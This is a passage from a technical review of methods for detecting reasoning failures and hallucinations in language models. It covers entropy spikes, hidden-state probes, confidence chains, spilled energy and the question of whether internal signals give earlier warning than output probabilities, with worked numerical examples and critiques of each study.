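A better test follows entropy around the point where an error occurs. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from two mathematics competitions, AMC and AIME. They split each solution into segments at blank lines and used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checks, to label each segment valid or invalid. An invalid segment introduces an error that prevents the model from reaching the right answer. A failure onset is an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one.

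Zhu and colleagues found that the average token entropy of a segment rose sharply at the onset of failure, and that invalid segments had a higher average entropy than valid ones overall. They conclude that entropy stays higher in the invalid segments that follow the onset.

The evidence that entropy spikes when an error begins is stronger than the evidence that it stays high afterward. In 43.5 percent of the traces, only one segment was invalid, so those traces cannot show whether entropy stays high in later invalid segments. The higher overall average for invalid segments also includes the onsets and pools segments from different problems. If harder problems produce both more entropy and more errors, invalid segments will have a higher average even if entropy drops back immediately after each mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe the spikes as localized and uncertainty elsewhere as stable.

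That description fits the city example, where the model makes an uncertain choice and then continues confidently from that choice. Zhu and colleagues found that the text after an onset was usually coherent and consistent with the false premise, and that wrong solutions were much longer than right ones.

More than 85 percent of the onsets fell in the first 30 percent of the trace. If errors occurred at a constant rate of 1 percent per step, only about 41 percent of the first errors in a 100-step trace would come that early. Some of the difference arises because wrong solutions are longer. An error at segment 20 is halfway through a 40-segment solution, but only a fifth of the way through if the model goes on to write 100 segments.

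Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment in failed traces and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20 percent of these traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so some failures came from an unlucky choice rather than a lack of knowledge. This doesn't measure how often the model recovers by itself, because the researchers removed the error before the model continued.

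They used these results to design GUARD, which checks for unusually high output entropy at the start of a new segment. When entropy spikes, GUARD generates three short continuations: the model's own, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. This could help when there are several plausible ways to continue, but it would also favor a wrong continuation if that continuation had low entropy.

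### Hallucination as a lasting state

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for persistence. It treats hallucination as a state that reasoning can enter and leave, rather than as a single event. Each sentence is a step with two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong, so a sentence that follows an error can be sound on its own and still belong to a bad prefix.

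Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 39 percent of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning had gone wrong by the end of 59 percent of steps. At least a fifth of the steps were therefore sound sentences that followed an earlier error.

The researchers trained one probe for each kind of label. Both probes take as input a weighted average of the hidden states within the current sentence, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The prefix probe also receives the step probe's score. Neither probe receives its own earlier outputs, so any information they use about previous sentences must come from the current sentence's hidden states.

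| Model | Step errors, AUROC | Bad prefix, all steps | Bad prefix, final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.922 |

These figures show that a model's hidden states contain usable information about whether its earlier reasoning went wrong, but that information may not be doubt. The probes are trained on error labels, and the hidden states also reflect the content of the text, including the mistake itself. In Llama, a step probe on layer 2 reached 0.827, compared with 0.880 at the best layer, so much of the signal was available after very little processing.

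One comparison does favor hidden states over output confidence. A classifier using 32 statistics of the chosen tokens' probabilities reached 0.747 on Llama's step errors, well below the hidden-state probe. But those statistics leave out the probabilities of the other tokens and the meaning of the sentence.

Lu and colleagues also observed that the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several sound steps. In one of their example traces, the step score dropped soon after the model corrected itself, while the prefix score declined slowly.

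This slow recovery is partly a result of the labelling method. Claude was told whether the final answer was right when it labelled the steps, and the last prefix label had to agree with that. The researchers discarded traces that broke this rule, so a trace with a wrong answer always ends in a bad state. They also discarded traces whose prefix label returned to "correct" after a long run of errors without a sound step to justify it.

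The training objective is also asymmetric. One of its terms penalises the prefix score c_prefix when it is lower than the step score c_step:

penalty = max(0, c_step − c_prefix)² × c_step²

If the step score is 0.9 and the prefix score is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9² = 0.29. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is zero. It therefore pushes the prefix score up after an alarm but never down after a correction. The detector can still learn from the prefix labels to lower the score, but the difference between how fast the score rises and how fast it falls may reflect the detector more than the model's hidden states.

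### The spread of hidden states over a response

Another approach is to combine all the steps of an answer into one score. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, propose that a model's hidden states move in a consistent direction when it recalls a fact, and wander when it lacks one. Their method, Global-Local Uncertainty (GLU), multiplies a measure of this wandering by a measure of token uncertainty:

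1. Take the hidden states of all T tokens in the answer at one layer, and compute the dot product of every pair.
2. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix and divide each by their sum, which gives shares λ that add up to 1.
3. Compute S = −log Σ λ², and divide it by roughly log T, its maximum.
4. Average the result over all layers to get the global score, G.
5. Compute the local score, U, from the most uncertain tokens. It is high when the leading candidates are close together and their raw scores are low.
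6. Use (1 + G) × U as the doubt score.

With only two tokens whose hidden states have equal length, G would be 0.03 if their cosine similarity were 0.98, 0.68 if it were 0.5, and 1 if the states were at right angles. The calculation resembles Wang and colleagues' effective rank, but they compared the last tokens of several answers, while GLU compares the tokens within one answer.

Medina and colleagues tested GLU on three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and six datasets. In 13 of the 18 combinations, its AUROC matched or beat those of both a score based on token evidence and one based on attention. GLU's average AUROC was 0.676, a small gain over the 0.655 reached by the average log-probability of the tokens, a basic output score. GLU did worst on long-form answers, where a measure of drift over a response might seem most useful. Its AUROC there was 0.496 for Qwen2.5-7B, about the same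 as guessing, and 0.358 for Gemma 3 12B, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers report that GLU catches confident errors that token entropy misses. On TriviaQA, the spread of hidden states helped separate right from wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B when token entropy was low. But the spread term G lies between 0 and 1, so it can at most double the local score U. An answer with U = 0.1 and the largest possible spread gets 0.2, which is still less than an answer with U = 0.3 and no spread. A very confident error will therefore keep a low doubt score. The researchers didn't test a variant that removed only G, so it's unclear how much the hidden states contribute.

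GLU also doesn't measure whether uncertainty grows or persists. Like the dispersion measures in SIVR, G doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so an answer whose states began scattered and then settled would get the same G as one with the same states in reverse order. GLU combines uncertainty from different steps without measuring how one step affects another.

### A running confidence score

The Recurrent Confidence Chain does take account of order. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, designed it because a model can be highly confident in the later steps of its reasoning after an early error. For each reasoning step i, the method averages the probabilities of the tokens most closely related to the previous step, which gives the step's confidence, q(i). It then updates a running score:

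p(i) = δ q(i) + (1 − δ) p(i−1)

The first score is p(1) = q(1), and δ sets the weight of the current step. Suppose the first step is an even guess and the next two are certain, so q is 0.5, 1 and 1. With δ = 0.4, the running score is 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.82. The final score is lower than the last step's own 1.0 because it still includes the uncertainty from the first step.

The score also gives the guess less weight with each step, even though the probability of the whole chain is still 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. After ten steps, the first one has a weight of only 0.6⁹, or 1 percent, and the score would be 0.995. With a smaller δ, the weight shrinks more slowly. At δ = 0.2, the first step keeps a weight of 13 percent. Mao and Venkat found that δ values between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best.

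They tested the method on Chinese university-entrance mathematics and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On the mathematics questions, the method's error was 3.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and 5.1 percent for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10.1 and 9.5 percent for the best alternatives. On CLadder, the method was slightly better than the best alternative for Qwen and slightly worse for Gemma.

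Good calibration doesn't show that the score can pick out wrong answers. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 produces a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Mao and Venkat report no AUROC, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing δ. The formula itself also carries low confidence forward, so even if the score detected errors well, that would show that a memory of earlier steps is useful to an observer, not that the model keeps one.

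### Spilled energy

The last method compares neighbouring steps directly, using only logits, the raw token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, start from a way of reading the softmax in which each logit is the negative energy of a piece of text. Under this reading, the logit of the token chosen at one step and the combined logits at the next step both describe the text so far, so they should match. The mismatch is the spilled energy. With the sign set so that larger values suggest an error, it is

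spill = Z(t+1) − s(t)

where s(t) is the logit of the token chosen at step t, and Z is the log of the sum of e raised to each logit at a step. If the chosen token has a logit of 14 and Z at the next step is 16, the spill is 2.

The probability of the chosen token is e^(s(t) − Z(t)), so we can split the spill into two familiar parts:

spill = −ln p(t) + Z(t+1) − Z(t)

The first part of the spill is the surprisal of the chosen token, and the second is the change in Z from one step to the next. If Z(t) is 14.7 in the example, the token had a probability of about 0.5, so surprisal contributes 0.7 to the spill and the change in Z contributes 1.3.

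The rules of probability don't require the spill to be zero. Adding 5 to every logit at the next step would raise the spill by 5 and leave all the output probabilities unchanged. A nonzero spill is therefore not a sign of an inconsistent model, but it may still be useful because it contains information that the softmax removes about the overall size of the logits.

Minut and colleagues first tested the method on sums of 13-digit numbers and created wrong answers by adding random offsets. The spill separated right from wrong sums even when the offset was between 1 and 10, and did so better than the logits alone. However, the model did not produce these errors itself, so the test measures whether it assigns a wrong digit low probability rather than whether it was uncertain while calculating.

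They then used nine datasets of questions and classification tasks with natural errors. The table gives the average AUROC. The single-step score uses Z alone, with the better of two ways of combining tokens. The probes are classifiers, and their results are averaged over different training datasets.

| Model | Spilled energy | Single-step score | Logit of chosen token | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
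| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.732 | 0.657 | 0.546 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.687 | 0.594 | 0.569 | 0.628 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.775 | 0.711 | 0.634 | 0.656 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.739 | 0.772 | 0.495 | 0.621 |
| Gemma-4B, instruct | 0.759 | 0.733 | 0.558 | not reported |
| Gemma-1B, instruct | 0.687 | 0.728 | 0.566 | not reported |

The comparison with the single-step score matters most here because it shows what the second step adds. Spilled energy did better than that score in four models and worse in two, so comparing steps often helps but not reliably. The probes did poorly partly because most were trained on a different dataset. When Minut and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset for Llama-3-8B instruct, the probes beat spilled energy on five of the nine, by 17 to 48 percentage points.

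Using spilled energy also requires locating the answer. Restricting it to the exact answer tokens, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital, raised the average AUROC by about 24 points. Elsewhere, it often gives false alarms at punctuation marks and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable. Because each value covers only two neighbouring steps, the method can't show whether doubt about an early guess lasts through the rest of an answer.

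## Does the internal signal come first?

A warning that arrives before a model writes an error could prevent the error instead of only flagging it afterward. Hidden states come first only if they give a usable warning at an earlier token than the output probabilities do. A high AUROC on finished answers can't show this, because it doesn't measure timing.

### What a fair test needs

To measure lead time, researchers have to mark the token where the error begins and set the thresholds of the hidden-state alarm and the output alarm so that both give false alarms equally often on correct text. The comparison should also include a classifier that uses only the text so far, because a model that is about to fail may hedge or repeat itself, which is visible without access to the hidden states.

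Unequal thresholds can make one signal appear to come first when neither does. Suppose a model writes "Australia's capital, a planned city, is Sydney", where the error begins at the tenth token, "Sydney". Suppose also that the hidden-state score and the output score are the same at every token, so neither leads the other, but the hidden-state alarm sounds above 0.45 and the output alarm above 0.8.

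| Token | 5: a | 6: planned | 7: city | 8: comma | 9: is | 10: Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Hidden-state alarm | – | – | sounds | – | – | sounds |
| Output alarm | – | – | – | – | – | sounds |

The hidden-state alarm sounds three tokens before the other alarm only because its threshold is looser. On correct text, the looser alarm might sound at one token in 20 and the stricter one at one in 100. An alarm that sounds at random at one token in 20 has a 40 percent chance of sounding at least once in the ten tokens before an error, so it will often look like an early warning.

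### The delay to beat

Engineers in quality control have a theory for a similar problem, which is how to notice quickly that a process has changed without raising too many false alarms. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied it to language models. The classical method keeps a running total of the evidence that the text has gone wrong:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(p₁ / p₀))

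Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of a token's measured features in hallucinated and in correct text. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. Suppose two correct tokens each contribute −0.5, and the three hallucinated tokens after them contribute 1.5, 2 and 2. S is then 0, 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, so with a threshold of 4.6 the alarm sounds at the third hallucinated token. Because S never falls below zero, a long correct passage can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

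The theory also gives an approximate lower limit on the average delay:

delay ≥ ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of correct tokens between false alarms and D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token provides. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 for a set of 33 features, including text statistics, signs of contradiction and token log-probabilities. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

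Real detectors were much slower. Itkin tested them on 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a dataset with hallucinated passages marked by human annotators. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the fastest detector had an average delay of 11.5 tokens but caught only 24 percent of the hallucinations. A detector that scored each token separately took 17.9 tokens and caught 40 percent. A detector can look fast by catching only the easy cases, so its delay means little without the share of hallucinations it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

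None of these detectors used hidden states, so their results are a baseline for alarms that do. In this framework, an alarm before the error counts as false. To establish that the signal comes first, researchers would have to show that alarms are more common just before errors than in correct text. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 10 percent of ten-token windows contain an alarm by chance. If 30 percent of the windows just before an error contained one, that would be good evidence that the signal precedes the error.

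The output signal can also be fast. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy spikes when reasoning goes wrong. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured an average rise in entropy from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of 1,136 hallucinated passages. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), the spike had a half-life of less than one token. A fair comparison therefore needs an output alarm based on single tokens, because averaging over a sentence would blur the spike.

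### Prediction of Prediction

Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, combines changes between layers with changes between decoding steps. At each step t, the method measures the angle between the normalized hidden states of neighbouring layers, using cosine distance:

d(t, l) = 1 − cos(h(t, l−1), h(t, l))

A weighted sum then combines the distances from all L layers:

D(t) = Σ w(l) d(t, l) / (L − 1)

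The weights w(l) start at 1 and change during training. If there are three layers, the distances are 0.1 and 0.3, and both weights are 1, then D is 0.2.

A small attention network also merges the hidden states of all layers into one vector, z(t). The drift is the change in this vector from the previous step, z(t) − z(t−1). A two-layer neural network takes z(t), the individual distances and the drift, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1 for the current step. The weighted sum D(t), which Badu describes as central, is not among these inputs, so it doesn't affect the risk score.

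The score for a whole answer is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.24 u − 0.12))

where u is the average of the step scores. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the risk for the whole answer can't fall below 0.47 or rise above 0.75, however sure the model is.

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.661 for a probe on the last layer and 0.542 for output entropy. A last-layer classifier of matched size reached 0.664, so classifier size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The distances alone reached 0.701. Semantic entropy with five sampled answers came close to the full method, at 0.741.

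TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Badu set aside 15 percent of the data for testing. If that split was used once, the AUROC was computed on about 123 questions. Assuming half of the answers were wrong, the standard formula gives a 95 percent margin of about plus or minus 0.09, so the true AUROC could plausibly be from 0.67 to 0.84. The 0.094 gap to the last-layer probe is borderline. Both methods scored the same questions, which makes the difference between them more precise, but its margin is still about 0.09 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The 0.014 lead over semantic entropy is well within the margin.

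The claim about timing is weaker still. Badu reports that the risk score crossed 0.70 within 1.2 tokens of the start of the error, on average, with a spread of 0.4. This doesn't show whether the score crossed the threshold before or after the error began. Badu also doesn't report a comparable delay for output entropy or a false-alarm rate for the threshold.

We can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate from two other figures. Of the tokens the method flagged, 71.8 percent belonged to wrong names or other wrong entities, and it flagged 68.4 percent of all such tokens. If one token in ten belonged to a wrong entity, the method would also have flagged about 3 percent of the correct tokens. Itkin compared detectors at a third of that rate, so the two delays can't be compared directly.

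### A head start within one step

A more general argument for early detection is that a model computes its hidden states before it emits the next token. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* that a probe could therefore flag a problem before the text appears. They rightly contrast this with methods that need the finished text, but the model also computes its output probabilities before it emits the token, so they could provide a warning just as early.

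To produce "Sydney", a 32-layer model passes the preceding token, "is", through its layers. A probe can read the hidden state after layer 16, and the output probabilities are ready after layer 32. The decoding rule then picks "Sydney". A system could withhold the word based on either signal.

The probe's signal precedes the model's output only by the time the remaining layers take to run. Badu measured 24.1 milliseconds per token for the model without a detector, so half the layers take roughly 12 milliseconds. The classifier uses some of that time. Salehmohamed and colleagues' classifiers took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds for a single answer. The signal therefore comes at most part of one forward pass early, which is a lead of zero tokens.

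For the internal signal to come first across decoding steps, the hidden states at "planned" or "city" would have to predict that "Sydney" is coming. The experiments by Salehmohamed and colleagues don't test this, because their classifiers take the hidden states from up to 96 decoding steps of a LLaMA-2-7B answer together and predict a single label for the whole answer. The researchers state that they do not claim to have fully solved early detection.

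### Finding the step where reasoning fails

It's hard to say where long reasoning goes wrong, because a model can recover from a mistake. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define failure by the model's remaining chance of reaching the right answer. They took wrong solutions that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave to hard mathematics problems, cut each solution at several points, and let the model continue from each cut 4 to 16 times. They estimated the chance of success from each point as the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reached the right answer.

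They consider a solution lost at the first point from which the success rate stays at or below 10 percent. Suppose eight rollouts from each of five successive cuts give 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0 right answers. The solution is lost at the fourth cut rather than the second, because the rate rises again at the third.

This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even when it starts from the bare problem. In a near miss, it could still have succeeded from every point tested. The third type, which the study calls a PIT, lies between these two and is a solution that passes a point of no return partway through. A useful monitor would treat these differently, for example by sampling again after a near miss but going back to an earlier step after a PIT.

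The main probe was a small transformer that took the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 as input and was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both model sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

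The probe also missed many failures even at the end of the solution. In the 8B model, it gave 81 percent of PITs and 47 percent of near misses at least a 50 percent chance of being right. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. The difference between PITs and near misses also depends on how the probe is trained. The main probe rated a random PIT as more likely to be right than a random near miss 76 percent of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but was trained partly on the rollout results, did so only 40 percent of the time.

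Locating the point of no return was harder. It typically comes 70 to 75 percent of the way through a solution, so a simple rule is to always predict the same fraction of the length, for example step 14 of a solution whose steps run from 0 to 20. Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps. In the 4B model, a probe trained for the task did not beat this rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 held-out PITs. Averaging the probes from five runs beat it, but only in one of two training setups. The probe had access to the whole solution, including everything after the failure, so its task was easier than detecting a failure while the model is still writing.

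These results don't rule out a usable signal in the hidden states. The labels are noisy, since a point from which 20 percent of continuations succeed has a 17 percent chance of producing no successes in eight rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main limit on their location results. Each step also contains at least 400 tokens, so the study could not detect a lead of a few tokens.

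Subhnil and colleagues found late points of no return, whereas Zhu and colleagues placed more than 85 percent of failure onsets in the first 30 percent of the text. The two studies used different models and problems, and they also defined onset differently. Zhu and colleagues marked the segment that introduced the error, while Subhnil and colleagues marked the point where recovery was no longer realistic. If an error appears at step 6 and recovery stops being realistic at step 15, an alarm at step 8 is two steps late by the first definition and seven steps early by the second. A claimed lead time is therefore meaningful only if the definition of onset is given.

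### Ranking finished solutions

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for hidden states over text. A Qwen3 model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a reward model picks one. The reward model is a transformer with about two million parameters that scores each solution using Qwen3's last-layer hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. It matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of four Qwen3 sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and four problem sets.

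Since the reward model scores finished solutions, this result doesn't measure lead time. It does help show how much hidden states add to the text, though the answer depends heavily on the text baseline. In one test on school mathematics problems, a small text model had an AUROC of only 0.519 for ranking solutions to the same problem, compared with 0.714 for the hidden states. Li and Zhu trained that text model from scratch on solutions to 500 problems, so it had to learn to read mathematics from very little data, while the hidden states came from a model that could already do so. On the hardest problems, a text verifier with seven billion parameters did better than the hidden-state model.

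Simple rules also came close to the accuracy of Li and Zhu's hidden-state model. In each setting, Li and Zhu compared the model with the best of several rules, such as picking the shortest solution or the one with the highest total log-probability. The model's accuracy ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower to 2.4 points higher. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results favours the rules, but the small differences are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that adding hidden states raised the AUROC of a strong output baseline by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

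One of Li and Zhu's experiments suggests that the signal becomes clearer late. They let Qwen3-4B reason at length before it wrote its answer. The reward model reached an AUROC of 0.884 using only hidden states from the final answer, but 0.672 when it also used those from the reasoning. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during reasoning may reflect a wrong idea that the model later abandons. If so, an early alarm would often flag mistakes that the model was about to fix.

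### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* comes closest to a fair test of early warning. It compares the signals 48 tokens into the reasoning and aims to include only solutions that have not yet stated an answer. This avoids unequal thresholds, because every method has the same tokens and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Its task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules.

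A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The log-probabilities of the tokens written so far reached only 0.515, barely better than guessing. This is evidence that hidden states can signal an error before these simple output scores do.

The probe's advantage over the text is less clear. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens scored 0.770, about the same as the probe. However, when the label came from the first answer the model stated rather than the last, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. In a second set of 1,164 questions, difficulty explained much of the probe's success. Log-probabilities and basic facts about the question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.734, though the true increase could be zero.

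Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies did so in 75 percent. The probe may also have been detecting how soon a solution would state its answer. Over a larger set of pairs, it scored the right solution higher 76 percent of the time when the wrong one would state its answer first, and 52 percent of the time otherwise. On school mathematics problems, it did so in only 53 percent of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

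### Before the first token

The earliest possible warning comes from the prompt alone. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) predict how likely a model is to answer a question wrongly. They sample ten answers to each training question and use the share of wrong ones as the target, so three wrong answers give a target of 0.3. An ordinary label based on one answer would be 0 or 1, and could change from one sample to the next.

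Their probe reads the hidden states of all prompt tokens at one layer and learns which ones to focus on. It gives each token j a weight

a(j) = e^(q · h(j)) / Σ e^(q · h(k))

where q is a learned vector and the sum runs over all prompt tokens k. The weighted average of the hidden states then goes into a logistic regression. If most of the signal is at the name of an obscure person, for instance, the probe can give that token most of the weight. A plain average would dilute it among all the other words.

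Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested the method on five models with up to about nine billion parameters, using questions that each came with a passage of text. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Prompt probe, one label per question | Prompt probe, share of wrong answers | Probe on the finished answer | Output entropy of the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.674 |
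| Natural Questions | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.587 |

Training on the share of wrong answers added 0.02 to 0.03 on average. The resulting prompt probe beat the entropy of the finished answer in 13 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. It did worst on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, where the probe on the finished answer had the largest advantage. Part of the uncertainty on such questions may arise only as the model works out its answer.

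The main tests don't show whether the probe beats the output probabilities available at the same moment. By the time the model finishes processing the prompt, it has computed a probability distribution for the first token of the answer, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not use that distribution as a baseline for these datasets.

Their additional tests come closer, because on questions with one-token answers the entropy of the answer is the entropy of the first token. On MMLU-Pro, entropy scored 0.650 and 0.723 for two Qwen2.5 models, while the probe trained on shares of wrong answers scored 0.536 and 0.570. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a prompt probe with ordinary labels scored between 0.842 and 0.932 across four models, beating entropy on each by 0.06 to 0.42.

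The BoolQ result is the best evidence here that, before the model generates any text, hidden states can provide information that first-token probabilities don't. But entropy is the same whether a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so a classifier trained on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would be a fairer baseline for the probe than entropy.

Even a perfect forecast from the prompt's hidden states would apply to the question and not to individual answers, because those states are the same for every answer the model samples. If a model gives the right answer seven times out of ten, the probe can at best put the risk of error at 30 percent each time. It can't identify the three wrong answers or the token at which each one goes wrong.
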